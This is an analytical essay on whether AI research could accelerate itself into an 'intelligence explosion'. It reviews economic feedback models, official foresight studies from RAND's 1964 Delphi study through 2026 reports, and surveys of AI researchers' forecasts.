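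The direct evidence for a large jump in speed is mostly opinion. In one survey, five researchers estimated how much full automation would speed up AI progress, and their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times. When they estimated each source of the speed-up separately, the combined figure was almost three times as high as when they gave a single answer. The survey can't establish how tight the bottleneck is, because so few people took part and their answers varied widely and depended so much on how the question was asked.

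Chips might also limit progress because some new algorithms may be useful only with more computing power. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as the improvement that growth in computing power does not explain. A 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham's group discusses, found that algorithms had improved much faster for large training runs than for small ones. If so, a machine that discovered many such algorithms on fixed hardware would gain little. But companies may have looked for algorithms that work at large scale because they were buying more chips every year, and researchers might have found different ones if the supply had been fixed.

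### A threshold of 15 percent

Cunningham and eight other economists tried to work out whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration. Two of them work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities. In a note for METR (2026), those two explained that assessing risk requires forecasting what AI will be able to do, and therefore knowing whether to expect an acceleration. They call the condition "self-sustaining acceleration" because they reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time.

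They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines an AI model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Judging by past models, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the main research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. With r at 1, progress sustains itself if doubling efficiency at least doubles research effort. A gain of 4.5 points must therefore double research effort, which works out to an increase of about 15 percent per point.

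To estimate the actual figure, they used a claim by Anthropic's staff that its AI had made them four times as productive. The company's best model had gained 16 points since early 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it concerns people's own tasks, which are only part of research. They concluded that AI was not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but the effect was growing stronger and might cross the threshold soon.

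The result is sensitive to r. Cunningham's group used a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also list a 2026 estimate that it rises tenfold. With the newer estimate, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, so the same 9 percent would exceed it. But if AI had only doubled the staff's productivity, the gain would be about 4 percent per point, below the threshold on either estimate. Research inputs may also have begun to grow faster, which would lower r and raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. The calculation is best used to identify what would need to be measured.

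Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to help with some parts of AI research much more than others, producing "growth spurts". For example, if the code that runs on the chips already achieves half of their theoretical speed, an AI system can at most double it. Progress would speed up for a while, then slow down because of the parts that AI can't yet improve. A forecaster who saw only the spurt could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion.

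### From research to the whole economy

Accelerating progress in software need not speed up the economy. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made the best-known argument for caution in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They modeled the economy as a set of tasks, some of which machines can do, and examined what happens when people need the results of all of them.

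For example, suppose 100 workers produce equal amounts of manufactured goods and personal care, and each worker can produce one unit of either. They make 50 units of each. If machines double productivity in manufacturing, the same workers can make 67 units of each, a third more. Three further doublings raise output to 80, 89, and then 94. Output never exceeds 100 units of each, because care still takes one worker per unit. Manufacturing productivity keeps doubling, but manufactured goods become so cheap that they make up very little of the value of total output, and nearly everyone ends up working in care.

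The limit rises if machines start to provide care as well. If they take over half of the remaining human work, the maximum output doubles, and if this happens every twenty years, output can keep growing at a steady rate. On this account, two centuries of automation are compatible with steady growth over the same period. A forecaster can't infer from that history that growth will stay steady once no human tasks remain, because the limit would then disappear. Aghion and his colleagues showed that full automation can make growth accelerate without end in some versions of the model, especially if machines also produce new ideas.

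Trammell and Korinek's review of this literature, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, concludes that machines able to do all production, including making more machines, would raise growth dramatically even if people still did the research. Machines that did all the research would speed up this rise but might not cause it alone. An intelligence explosion inside AI companies is therefore neither necessary nor clearly sufficient for explosive economic growth.

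Nobel laureate economist William Nordhaus searched economic statistics for signs of an approaching singularity in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a 2015 working paper published in 2021. If computers were becoming good substitutes for everything else, productivity growth should be rising, and the owners of capital should be receiving a growing share of national income. He concluded from such tests that the singularity was not near. His data end before today's AI systems existed. The tests would also miss an acceleration that had not yet spread beyond a few companies, so they are better at detecting an economic explosion under way than at warning of one early.

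Tom Davidson took the opposite view of the long run in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* He defined explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year, which doubles output every 2.6 years, and judged it a serious possibility this century. He reasoned that AI able to replace workers could restore Kremer's feedback between population and ideas, because output could be used to build more machine workers, and their number could grow much faster than any human population. His conclusion depends on whether AI could replace people in nearly all tasks.

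The best-known low estimate comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by Daron Acemoglu, another Nobel laureate. He started from estimates that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks in the American economy and that using it would be profitable within ten years for about 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. With a cost saving of about 14 percent on each, he calculated that total productivity would rise by no more than about 0.66 percent over the decade.

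Acemoglu estimated what existing kinds of AI would do to existing tasks over ten years. He left out AI systems that transform research itself, so his estimate contains no feedback loop and is weak evidence against an intelligence explosion. It is still a useful warning against assuming that impressive technology quickly becomes economic growth. More recent figures suggest that his estimate may be too low even for the question he asked. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years, more than twice Acemoglu's figure for ten. But nine in ten had seen no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years, and executives are often too hopeful about new technology.

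The wider economy could also strengthen the feedback. More capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data, which make AI more capable. In a 2026 paper, Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues worked out how such loops combine, and Cunningham's group used their result. The strengths of the loops add up, and progress accelerates if the total exceeds 1. If the loop through software had a strength of 0.7 and the loops through chips and data added 0.4, the total would be 1.1, so progress could sustain its own acceleration even though software alone could not. Loops through revenue already operate, since companies with better AI can afford more chips. Loops that depend on building factories and power stations are slower and may also meet political resistance. Local opposition in the United States stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

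Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in "narrow" capabilities is more likely in the near term than one in "broad" capabilities. AI might improve rapidly at software, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, but slowly at work where success is hard to define. It could then solve old mathematical problems while growth statistics remained disappointing. A narrow acceleration might still spread if, for instance, AI researchers found a way for AI to learn new jobs from very few examples.

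### Can thinking replace everything else?

Optimists and sceptics about acceleration mostly use the same equations but disagree about whether a huge supply of machine thinking can make up for whatever remains scarce. Davidson and Houlden assume that it can replace experiments fairly well. Aghion and his colleagues show what follows if it can't replace some human work, and Nordhaus considered substitution the key question in his own model. The returns to research effort also matter, but with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, switching from human to machine researchers would never more than double the pace of research, even if those returns were favourable.

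Past data are unlikely to settle the question, because no company has had 900 times as much thinking with the same number of chips. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the existing data are too weak and the models too crude, and that targeted experiments would teach forecasters more. A company could randomly give some research teams more people and others more chips, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest using AI systems in place of the extra people. An even cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the chips or both. Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to publish how much of their research budget goes to staff, experiments and running AI systems, since outsiders have no reliable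 figures for the last.

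## What professional foresight studies have said since the 1960s

In 1963, while Good was drafting his paper on ultraintelligent machines, Gordon and Helmer, two forecasters working for the RAND Corporation, asked experts when computers might become the most significant intelligence on earth. They published the results in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). The study made the Delphi method widely known, and governments have commissioned similar forecasts ever since.

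### The 1964 Delphi study

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of those 82 worked or consulted for RAND. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires, about two months apart.

Members of the science panel first listed inventions they thought were urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. Gordon and Helmer condensed the answers into 49 items. In the second round, members estimated the probability that each item would be achieved in each of a series of periods, and the organisers worked out the year by which each member gave it a 50% chance of being achieved. The median of those years became the group's forecast, and the quartiles showed how widely members disagreed. In the third round, members whose dates fell outside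 the middle of the group had to explain why. In the fourth, everyone saw a summary of the minority's reasons before answering again.

The science and automation panels both considered "computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth", which is close to Good's ultraintelligent machine. Members of the automation panel disagreed widely, and at least a quarter of them gave the event less than an even chance of ever happening. The item is missing from the science panel's final list of 31 breakthroughs, although that list includes telepathy and the control of gravity.

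Gordon and Helmer thought the wording was part of the problem, so they instead asked the automation panel about a machine that "comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150". The median answer was 1995, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. For the last round, they explained that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990, and the middle half narrowed to 1984 through 2000.

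They offered this as an example of how clearer wording can help a panel agree, but the panel had agreed about a different question. A machine could do well on an IQ test without being the most significant intelligence on earth or being able to design another machine. The panel also agreed unusually closely for a forecast this far ahead. The range of dates in the study typically spanned about as many years as the event was away, which would have been 26 here, but this panel's range was only 16. No machine met the description by 2000. On average, fewer than fifteen people answered each questionnaire, so a quarter of a panel was only three or four people, and neither the early disagreement nor the later agreement is much evidence of what experts in general thought.

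Neither panel's final list has an item about what would happen after such a machine existed. The nearest item is a direct link between a person's brain and a computer to extend the person's intelligence. The automation panel's median date for this link was 2010 and the science panel's was 2020, but a quarter of the science panel's answers were "never". Gordon and Helmer were surprised that some respondents imagined using computers as "colleagues" rather than as servants or slaves.

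Gordon and Helmer also combined the panels' answers into a sketch of the world in 2000. It includes machines with high IQs, robots doing menial work, a universal language and people who have landed on Mars. Each development has its own date, and Gordon and Helmer did not ask whether the clever machines would bring the other dates forward, as an intelligence explosion would. Gordon worked on this weakness with a colleague, H. Hayward, and in 1968 they published cross-impact analysis, a technique in which forecasters estimate how one event would change the probability of each of the others.

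The Delphi method could handle an unlikely disaster. The war panel put the chance of another major war within 25 years at about 20 percent, which Gordon and Helmer called "clearly intolerable". Its members suggested 42 ways to reduce the danger and judged how effective, desirable and likely each would be. Nearly all members of the automation panel expected unemployment to be a very serious problem, and they similarly rated ten remedies, including retraining and a shorter working week. The panels also estimated when machines would outthink people, but they proposed no plan for dealing with it.

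### Long lists of inventions

Forecasts of this kind spread quickly. *Analysis of the Future* (Helmer, 1967) described planning agencies in many countries that were looking further ahead and replacing guesswork with systematic analysis. By the time RAND published a critical analysis of the Delphi method, companies, governments and universities had produced hundreds of such studies, including some in Japan and the Soviet Union.

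Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute took machine intelligence more seriously than most. In *The Year 2000* (1967), they expected computers to match or surpass some of the most distinctively human intellectual abilities by the end of the century, perhaps including creative ones. They thought that if computing capacity kept growing tenfold every two or three years, people would have to reconsider all their ideas about the limits of computers.

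Kahn and Wiener also listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000, 25 that were less likely but important, and ten radical possibilities. "True" artificial intelligence was first among the 25. None of the 135 items was a machine that improves machines. They came close to accepting that machines would reach parity with humans, at least in some abilities, and gave a date for it, but they did not claim that progress would accelerate.

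Their main forecast was a "surprise-free" projection, which continued existing trends and assumed that nothing startling would interrupt them. They knew that a future without surprises was unlikely, so they added variations, but most of these concerned politics, war and economic growth.

Japan's government adopted the Delphi method on a much larger scale. Its Science and Technology Agency ran the first national survey in 1970 and 1971, and the government has repeated it about every five years. The eleventh survey, published in 2019, covered 702 topics and looked ahead to 2050. Respondents judge how important each topic is, when it will become technically possible and when society will adopt it.

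Later checks found that roughly two-thirds of the topics in the earliest surveys had come true at least in part. This is a respectable record, better than Good's or Vinge's. But the surveys forecast separate inventions, most of which depended on ordinary research by people, so their record gives no reason to trust or distrust the same experts on whether research itself will speed up. A list of 702 separate topics is also poorly suited to a development that would change the dates of all the others.

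### Government and intergovernmental reports since 2012

In recent years, official foresight studies have relied more on scenarios than on lists of dates. Readers can compare these studies by checking whether the forecasters mention AI progress that speeds itself up, whether they give it a probability, and whether they treat it as a case to plan for.

The National Intelligence Council, which advises the heads of the US intelligence agencies, published a *Global Trends* report every four or five years. The 2012 edition, *Global Trends 2030*, discussed automation and robotics, but none of its eight "black swans", unlikely events that would cause great disruption, involved AI. The list included a severe pandemic, a solar storm and a reformed Iran. In the 2017 edition, the council's analysts wrote that AI and robotics might speed up technological change beyond all past experience, and reported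 worries about whether workers could adapt.

*Global Trends 2040* (2021) lists "runaway AI" in a short passage on existential risks, along with engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. It describes such events as unlikely, hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for, and recommends building resilience in advance. It does not explain how AI might run away, and none of its five scenarios for 2040 is about that risk. It was the last edition published before the Director of National Intelligence announced in August 2025 that she was closing the group that wrote the series.

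Britain's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on science and runs a foresight programme, wrote five scenarios for 2030 for *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023). They differ in how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. In one, a large company launches a system that it calls AGI, and the evidence seems to support the claim. In another, AI disappoints. The office could not rule out that a future system might threaten humanity's existence, though it added that many experts thought this very unlikely. The office was asking the government to plan for very capable AI within seven years, a big change from the 2012 list of black swans, but its scenarios do not centre on machines that improve machines.

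*Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, addresses the question more directly. It describes four paths, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In the fourth, AI matches or surpasses people in most or all of the abilities the OECD considered, and one possible reason is that AI research becomes automated. The OECD's analysts judged all four paths plausible and did not rank them. They therefore treated acceleration as an ordinary possibility, but readers can't tell whether they thought its chance was nearer 5 percent or 50.

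For the World Economic Forum's 2026 *Global Risks Report*, more than 1,300 survey respondents rated the severity of 33 risks over two years and over ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years but fifth over ten, which shows that many respondents expect the harm from AI to grow. However, the item covers anything from job losses to loss of control over AI, so a respondent could rate it highly without having heard of an intelligence explosion.

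More than 100 experts, led by Yoshua Bengio, wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* with the backing of over 30 countries. They considered it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 would slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically, for example because AI could speed up AI research. They gave no probabilities. They also made no policy recommendations, because their task was to assess the science.

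| Document | Self-reinforcing progress named? | Probability given? | A case to plan for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and Helmer, 1964 | No | No, only dates for clever machines | No |
| *Global Trends 2030*, 2012 | Not among its "black swans" | No | No |
| *Global Trends 2040*, 2021 | Only as "runaway AI", without explanation | Described as low, with no figure | Only through general resilience |
| Government Office for Science, 2023 | Not as the basis of a scenario | No | Very capable AI is, acceleration is not |
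| OECD, 2026 | Yes | No | Yes, as one of four paths |
| *Global Risks Report 2026* | Not among the 33 risks | No, only rankings of severity | Only harm from AI in general |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Yes | No | Described as plausible, with no recommendations |
| Sarma and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | No | Yes |

The probability column is the most surprising because it contains no figures. Scenario writers usually avoid probabilities because they fear readers will prepare only for the most likely case. But in 1964 RAND's war panel gave a probability for a catastrophe, and AI researchers have repeatedly given one for an intelligence explosion when surveyed. Official forecasters could do the same.

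### RAND's 2026 review

RAND returned to machine intelligence on its own initiative 62 years after its Delphi study. Sarma and colleagues describe how others make forecasts, why forecasters disagree and what governments can do in the meantime, but they make no forecast of their own.

One of the main disagreements among forecasters, called the "takeoff crux", is about how quickly AI would improve after it matched people at key intellectual tasks, and whether outsiders would notice in time to respond. The idea of a rapid rise is traced to Good. Some forecasters expect a rapid rise inside AI companies within months or weeks, perhaps before the wider economy has changed much. Others expect a gradual rise, in which weaker systems have visible effects first. A third group expects bottlenecks to hold progress back whoever does the research.

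The term "gradual" can be misleading. Sarma and colleagues use Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Someone who expects a slow takeoff in this sense still expects faster growth than the world has ever had. The forecasters who doubt a rapid rise are those who expect the bottlenecks to persist.

Sarma and colleagues review four methods: surveys of experts, crowd forecasts and prediction markets, the extension of measured trends, and models based on computing power, which descend from Moravec's. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model of 2020 estimates when developers will be able to afford enough computing power to train a system comparable in various ways to a brain. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050, and later analysts who put newer trends into such models got dates around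 2030. These forecasts, like Moravec's, depend on a very uncertain estimate of the brain's computing power.

In 2023 Tom Davidson added the feedback from automated research. He found that, under a wide range of assumptions, it takes only a few years to get from AI that slightly helps researchers to AI that can replace them. This is the closest thing in the review to a professional forecast of an intelligence explosion. But his result depends mainly on how fast AI takes over research tasks, which he had to assume, and no independent team has systematically tried to reproduce it.

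Sarma and colleagues think the whole field is immature. In one analysis of 95 old predictions about AI, experts' predictions were indistinguishable from other people's. AI models soon reach the top of tests that were meant to challenge them for years, and companies sometimes help pay for the tests used to judge them. Sarma and colleagues consider the growth in computing power and investment and the general shift towards earlier predicted dates to be robust evidence, but they give little weight to any particular year.

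Extending a trend can't reveal a sudden break in it, so Sarma and colleagues would also watch the share of AI research that AI systems do, which they consider the most relevant warning sign of a rapid rise. That share could grow without progress speeding up, because companies may need more and more automation just to keep progress at its present pace. The companies also own the best data.

They advise American agencies to include a rapid rise among the contingencies they prepare for, and to decide in advance what would make them reconsider their assumptions. They suggest two such signs: AI systems independently completing software projects that last several weeks, and the substantial automation of more than half of AI research. They don't want these signs to trigger a response automatically. AI has already passed several milestones that once seemed remarkable, such as professional examinations,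 and policy did not change dramatically after any of them.

Sarma and colleagues also take the case against such planning seriously. Money spent on a speculative danger can't be spent on a present one, and hasty rules may protect large companies from smaller competitors. They also note that if a possible catastrophe is bad enough, people can use it to justify almost any expense. In response, they favour measures that would be useful on any timetable, such as hiring technical experts and testing AI systems independently. These measures are sensible, but an agency can take all of them without deciding whether it believes in a rapid rise, and some would take too long to help if one came within a few years.

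### How a study comes to leave the case out

A foresight study can leave out an intelligence explosion because of its method, without anyone having argued against the idea. Gordon and Helmer admitted that their method could not uncover unexpected breakthroughs and had to concentrate on events that people could extrapolate from the present. Kahn and Wiener deliberately built the same limit into their main projection. An intelligence explosion would break existing trends, so neither approach was well suited to considering one.

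Averaging removes more of the extreme forecasts. When Gordon and Helmer repeated a question, the spread between the quartiles typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original width. One objection to their study was that the emphasis on medians worked against the "far-out predictor", who might turn out to be right. They partly accepted this, and thought they should have pressed harder for the minority's reasons, which might have led them to keep some items they had rejected early.

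Forecasters may also leave out an intelligence explosion because including it would complicate the rest of their work. Suppose Ines Moreau, the invented forecaster who puts the chance of an explosion at 9 percent, has to estimate road traffic in 2050. If she includes the explosion, she needs a second estimate of commuting, fuel and freight for a world she can hardly describe, and her minister can do little with that estimate. She may reasonably leave the explosion out, but she should then tell the minister that her forecast holds only if there isn't one, a condition few official forecasters state.

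*The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* proposes that a very uncertain forecast can still be useful if it helps people separate the uncertainty they could reduce from the uncertainty they can't. By that standard, Moreau's omission does more harm than a wide range of dates would, because it leaves the minister unaware of the uncertainty.

How much we can infer from a study's omission of the subject depends on its date. In 1964 Good had not yet published his best-known paragraph, and RAND's panels had at least considered machines that would outclass people. By 2012 the idea was decades old, and academic forecasters had argued over Kurzweil's version of it in their own journal. Intelligence analysts who included solar storms and a reformed Iran could have included it too. They probably judged that it didn't merit a policymaker's attention, which is a weaker judgement than thinking it impossible.

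The change by 2026 is real, but it didn't happen independently at the OECD, the *International AI Safety Report* and RAND, which drew on overlapping research and some of the same people. Bengio, who chaired the safety report, also signed Chan and colleagues' warning about an intelligence explosion. Sarma and colleagues thank Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects AI to transform the world soon, for comments on their review. They also thank Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who expects AI to spread slowly, like earlier technologies. A small group of specialists has persuaded official forecasters to include the possibility of a rapid rise, but those forecasters have not yet said how likely they think it is.

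## Surveys and panels of AI researchers

AI researchers have given the probabilities that official forecasters leave out. Since 2012 surveyors have asked them how likely machines are to far surpass people within two years of matching them, and the typical answer has been 10 or 20 percent. But most surveys have been mainly about when machines will reach human level, and the answers depend heavily on who replies and how the question is worded.

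### From Michie to Asilomar

In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher who had worked with Good and Turing on German codes, surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. He reported the answers a year later in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, an article in *Nature*. He asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs, which was as close as he came to asking whether progress would speed up. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Almost nobody expected computers with adult human intelligence in under 20 years, and the rest were split fairly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and longer.

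A substantial part of Michie's sample therefore shared one of Good's worries, though not necessarily his reasoning, since machines could take over gradually without ever designing better machines.

In February 2009, Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), brought about two dozen prominent researchers together at Asilomar in California, where they considered the possibility of an intelligence explosion. The chairs of this panel, which Thorstad cites, reported that August that there was "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion". Members were also sceptical about a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. Some members still wanted more research to define an intelligence explosion properly and estimate how likely its different versions were.

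The panel is good evidence that in 2009 senior researchers did not expect an intelligence explosion, but it published no vote or probabilities, so it is poor evidence of how unlikely they thought one was. Its members could have agreed on the same statement whether they all put the chance at 1 percent or mostly put it at 20 percent.

### Two years or thirty

A month after Asilomar, researchers who were trying to build human-level AI held their own conference, and 21 of them filled in a questionnaire. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel (2011) published the results as *How long until human-level AI?* in the same forecasting journal that had reviewed Kurzweil. The median respondent gave even odds of a machine passing the Turing test (holding a conversation that people can't tell from a human's) by 2040. The median dates for Nobel-quality science and for a superhuman machine were both 2045.

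So this group expected machines to surpass people about five years after learning to imitate them. The last two dates are the same, which also suggests that many respondents saw little gap between a machine that does first-rate science and one that outperforms everyone. But the survey had only 21 respondents, and most people who attend a conference on building human-level AI already believe it is possible.

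The respondents' answers about funding fit less well with a feedback loop. When Baum and his colleagues asked them to imagine a very large increase in funding, their predicted dates moved by only a few years. Funding mainly buys more researchers and computers. If many more of both would hardly have sped up the arrival of the first machine, many machine researchers might not speed up the arrival of its successors either, unless the respondents thought the work would become much easier once the first machine existed.

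In *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025, first published in 2016), Müller and Bostrom asked more directly about the period after human-level machines. In 2012 and 2013 they surveyed four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two meetings on human-level AI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 (31 percent) replied.

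Respondents had to assume that machines would one day carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They then estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and within thirty years. The median answers were 10 percent and 75 percent. Among the 29 replies from the most-cited authors, the medians were lower, at 5 percent and 50 percent. These authors also expected human-level machines later, giving even odds by 2050, compared with 2040 for the whole sample.

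Only the two-year answer has much to do with an intelligence explosion, because over thirty years machines could go from typical human performance to far beyond it without progress speeding up. The best estimate of a sudden rise for the whole sample was therefore about one in ten. Respondents still gave about a one in three chance that the outcome would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

Whether researchers gave dates at all depended partly on the question. Müller and Bostrom describe a poll at a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, where AI got its name. The organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Forty-one percent of respondents said in more than 50 years, and another 41 percent said never.

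### The explosion question

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has run the longest series of surveys. It invites everyone who has recently published at leading AI conferences, rather than relying on people who chose to attend a meeting about the subject. Katja Grace and colleagues reported the 2016 survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). The organisers repeated it in 2022, 2023 and December 2024, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical across rounds.

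The organisers ask about acceleration in two ways. In the first, described in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point. They then say how likely it is that, as a result, "the rate of global technological improvement will dramatically increase" (for instance, tenfold) within two years and within thirty years of that point.

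The second question presents an argument much like Good's, with figures. The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and in less than five years this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times faster. Respondents choose how likely the argument is to be "broadly correct", from "quite unlikely" (0 to 20 percent) to "quite likely" (81 to 100 percent).

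| Survey | Replies and response rate | Median chance of a dramatic speed-up within two years of HLMI | Is the explosion argument broadly correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 20% | Half said "about even" or higher |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 20% | Median answer "about even" |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 20% | Median answer "about even" |

In 2016, 12 percent of respondents thought the argument quite likely to be correct, 17 percent likely, 21 percent about even, 24 percent unlikely and 26 percent quite unlikely. These opinions are too widely spread to describe AI researchers as either accepting or rejecting the argument. Seven years earlier, the Asilomar chairs had reported overall scepticism.

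The answers behind the median of 20 percent were similarly spread out. In 2016, a quarter of respondents gave the speed-up a chance of 50 percent or more, and another quarter gave it 5 percent or less. People answering such questions like round numbers, so the median could easily stay at 20 while many individuals changed their minds. That makes the unchanged median weak evidence of a settled view, even though HLMI came to seem much closer over the same years.

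The 20 percent and the "about even" both concern a roughly tenfold speed-up, but they need not conflict, because the questions differ. The second question allows five years instead of two, counted from when AI does nearly all research, which might happen before HLMI. It also concerns an argument that a loop *could* have this effect, and someone might find that argument sound but still expect regulation or a shortage of chips to prevent the result. The 20 percent is therefore closer to a forecast than the "about even" is, since the latter is more a judgment of Good's logic.

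Both questions concern technology in general, whereas Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion by the speed of AI progress. AI could advance ten times faster while clinical trials and the construction of power stations took as long as they do now. A respondent who expected this would give a low answer to a question about global technology, so the 20 percent may understate how many expect a rapid rise in machine intelligence. But when Grace and colleagues asked in 2016 how likely machines were to be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of HLMI, the median answer was only 10 percent.

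The thirty-year answers deserve more attention than they have received. In both 2016 and 2022, the median respondent gave an 80 percent chance of a dramatic speed-up within thirty years of HLMI. Unlike Müller and Bostrom's thirty-year question, this one is about the rate of progress, so steady improvement would not count. Most of these researchers apparently expect something like Good's acceleration eventually, but doubt that it will be sudden. No official study from 1964 to 2021 planned for technology improving ten times faster than now.

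The 2023 respondents gave even odds of HLMI by 2047. If the 20 percent chance of a dramatic speed-up within two years is the same whenever HLMI arrives, the unconditional chance that HLMI arrives by 2047 and sets off such a speed-up is about 10 percent (0.50 × 0.20). This estimate is rough, because medians from separate questions can't strictly be multiplied when the median respondent on one may not be the median respondent on the other. But it is close to the 9 percent figure from Ines Moreau, who would not call herself a believer.

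Surveyors collected the most recent answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Two press reports focus on danger and do not mention the explosion question: Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) from Hungary and SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* from the Czech Republic. Asked for the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, respondents gave a mean of about 18 percent and a median of 10 percent, up from a median of 5 percent a year earlier.

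The press had covered the previous round in much the same way. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines in January 2024 all reported some version of a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. That figure doesn't measure belief in acceleration, because the question doesn't specify how the catastrophe comes about. In the 2024 survey, 46 percent of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals, while 83 percent were that concerned about AI making false information easier to spread.

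### When "every task" comes before "every occupation"

Researchers' forecasts have moved a long way since 2016, but they also differ enormously depending on which of two questions is asked. One group estimates when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Another group estimates when machines could do the same for every occupation.

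| Survey | Even odds of HLMI by | Even odds of automating all occupations by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 date of HLMI, where the paper on the 2023 survey has 2060.)

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date given for occupations should therefore be no later than the date given for tasks. Slow adoption by companies cannot explain a later date, since the organisers ask when automation becomes feasible, not when it happens. Nor can the gap reflect a difference between cautious and enthusiastic researchers, because the organisers assign people to the two questions at random.

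Most of the gap looks like a framing effect, in which people answer the same question differently depending on its wording. Respondents in the occupations group first consider particular jobs, such as truck driver, surgeon and AI researcher, and try to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a hard case probably makes full automation seem more remote to them than to people who have thought only about "every task". Portfolio reports that the organisers are not sure why the gap is so large, but suspect that differences in definition and wording both contribute.

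Answers to both questions also show a smaller framing effect. Half the respondents name the year by which the chance reaches a given level, such as 50 percent, and half give the chance that it will happen within a given number of years. People tend to give earlier dates when they name the year. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing can shift dates by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

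Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers for AI Impacts to include both groups. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reports that researchers see a 20 percent chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. The survey's headline result was a 50 percent chance by 2047. Adamczewski recommends quoting the range instead of the median year, which seems right, since the choice between the two questions affects the forecasts more than anything the respondents learned between 2016 and 2024.

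The way the question is framed also affects forecasts of when a feedback loop could begin. In the 2016 survey, the median date for automating the job of AI researcher was decades later than the median date for HLMI. Respondents who thought about jobs one at a time expected their own to be among the last automated, whereas Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be among the first. A forecaster who relied on the jobs answers would expect machines to take over surgery and shop work long before they started to speed up AI development.

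We don't know how much different wording would change the answers about acceleration. The 20 percent is conditional on HLMI, so the dispute over dates doesn't apply to it. But if a few preliminary questions can add more than half a century to a predicted date, asking people to list everything that could slow down machine researchers might lower the 20 percent considerably, and asking them to imagine a million such researchers might raise it.

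### The people who do not reply

Most people who receive these surveys do not reply. In December 2024 the organisers emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. They received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10 percent, and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. The rate has fallen in every round.

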